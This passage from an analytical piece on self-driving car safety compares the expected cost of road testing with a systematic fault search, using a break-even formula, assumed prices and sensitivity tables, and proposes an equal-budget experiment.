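Take the fault that causes one failure in 4 million miles, and suppose that it will eventually cause a failure in public if nobody finds it first. The following prices are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works:

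- A mile of road testing costs $3. An hour of driving at 25 miles per hour then costs $75, which has to cover the safety driver, the car, the data and a review of needless interventions.
- A systematic search costs $1 million for computers and engineers. It produces 500 false reports, each of which costs $1,000 to check, and has a 30 per cent chance of finding the fault.
- Field discovery costs $20 million, somewhat more than Cruise's fines and settlement together.

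| Choice | Searching | Checking false reports | Chance of a miss | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search before release | $0 | $0 | 100% | $20.0 million |
| Road testing, 2 million miles | $6 million | Included | 61% | $18.1 million |
| Road testing, 12 million miles | $36 million | Included | 5% | $37.0 million |
| Systematic search | $1 million | $0.5 million | 70% | $15.5 million |

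The systematic search is the cheapest option here, but it will probably miss the fault. Driving the 12 million miles needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding the fault costs more than the failure the testing is meant to prevent. Repeating those miles for a new release every six weeks would cost a company about $310 million a year.

Two million miles is close to the best distance for road testing. If D is the cost of field discovery, r the failure rate and c the cost of a mile, then one more mile costs c and reduces the expected cost of discovery by D × r × exp(−rn). These are equal when

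n = ln(D × r / c) / r.

With the figures above, n is 2.04 million miles. If D × r is less than c, n is negative, which means that even the first mile costs more than it saves. For this fault at $3 a mile, that happens when field discovery costs less than $12 million.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and lets the developer choose the best distance for road testing in each case.

| Changed assumption | Best road test | Systematic search |
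|---|---|---|
| None | $18.1 million | $15.5 million |
| Field discovery costs $100 million | $37.4 million | $71.5 million |
| A test mile costs $1 | $10.4 million | $15.5 million |
| The search cannot trigger the fault | $18.1 million | $21.5 million |
| Observers on the road recognise one failure in five | $20.0 million (no driving) | $15.5 million |

Three of these changes make road testing the cheaper choice. The most important is the cost of field discovery, because it varies so much and nobody knows it in advance. Road testing is cheaper when that cost is above about $32 million, even though expensive failures are a common argument for systematic analysis. A search with a 30 per cent chance of success leaves a 70 per cent chance of a $100 million failure, while a developer can always reduce the risk further by driving more miles.

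That advantage depends on the search's chance of success staying at 30 per cent. If a better simulator raised it to 80 per cent at the same price, the expected cost would be $21.5 million when a failure costs $100 million, and the search would again be the cheaper option. A search cannot succeed if the simulator lacks the trigger, so a developer gains more from finding out what the simulator lacks than from rerunning the same scenarios.

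The cost per mile matters nearly as much. Road testing becomes cheaper than the search when a mile costs less than about $2, and a company whose cars already carry paying passengers may spend only a few cents more per mile to record and review their driving. But problems are then discovered in service, with passengers and other road users exposed to them, instead of in tests with a safety driver. The calculation includes injuries to these people only if someone adds them to the cost of discovery in service.

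False reports matter less at these prices, and the search loses its advantage over road testing only if it produces more than about 3,100 of them. Running a search can be very cheap, as with the stroke models that a language model audited in 16 minutes each, so paying people to check the reports may cost more than the search itself. False reports can also lower the search's chance of success, because an engineer who has dismissed 3,000 of them may overlook the report that matters.

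The developer can also do both. If a failure would cost $100 million, a search followed by about 7 million miles of road testing has an expected cost of $34.7 million, compared with $37.4 million for road testing alone. The saving is modest because the calculation covers only one fault. In practice, each method checks for all faults at once, and the two will often find different ones.

### What an equal-budget experiment would have to measure

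The search's chance of success is the least certain number in this calculation. Developers could measure it by giving two teams the same system and budget, with one team testing on the road and the other inspecting the network. The experiments described earlier compared tools at equal numbers of labels or runs, but none compared road testing with inspection at equal cost.

At $3 a mile, a budget of $10 million pays for 3.3 million miles and gives the road team a 57 per cent chance of finding a fault that causes one failure in 4 million miles. The inspection team would need a better chance of finding it on the same budget, which must also cover the time it spends on false reports. A test with only one fault would give little evidence of which method is better. With 30 independent faults of this rarity in the same car, the road team should find about 17, and a clear difference between the teams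 would be useful evidence.

The organisers would know the number of faults only if they had planted them, and planted faults may be easier to see in a network's activations than natural ones. They could instead use an old release whose faults were discovered after it went into service, and withhold the recall reports from both teams. If those faults were known to be dangerous, the road team could not drive the old release among the public and would have to use recordings or a closed track. The recordings would come from a car running different software, so the result would depend partly on how well a replay can show what the old release would have done.
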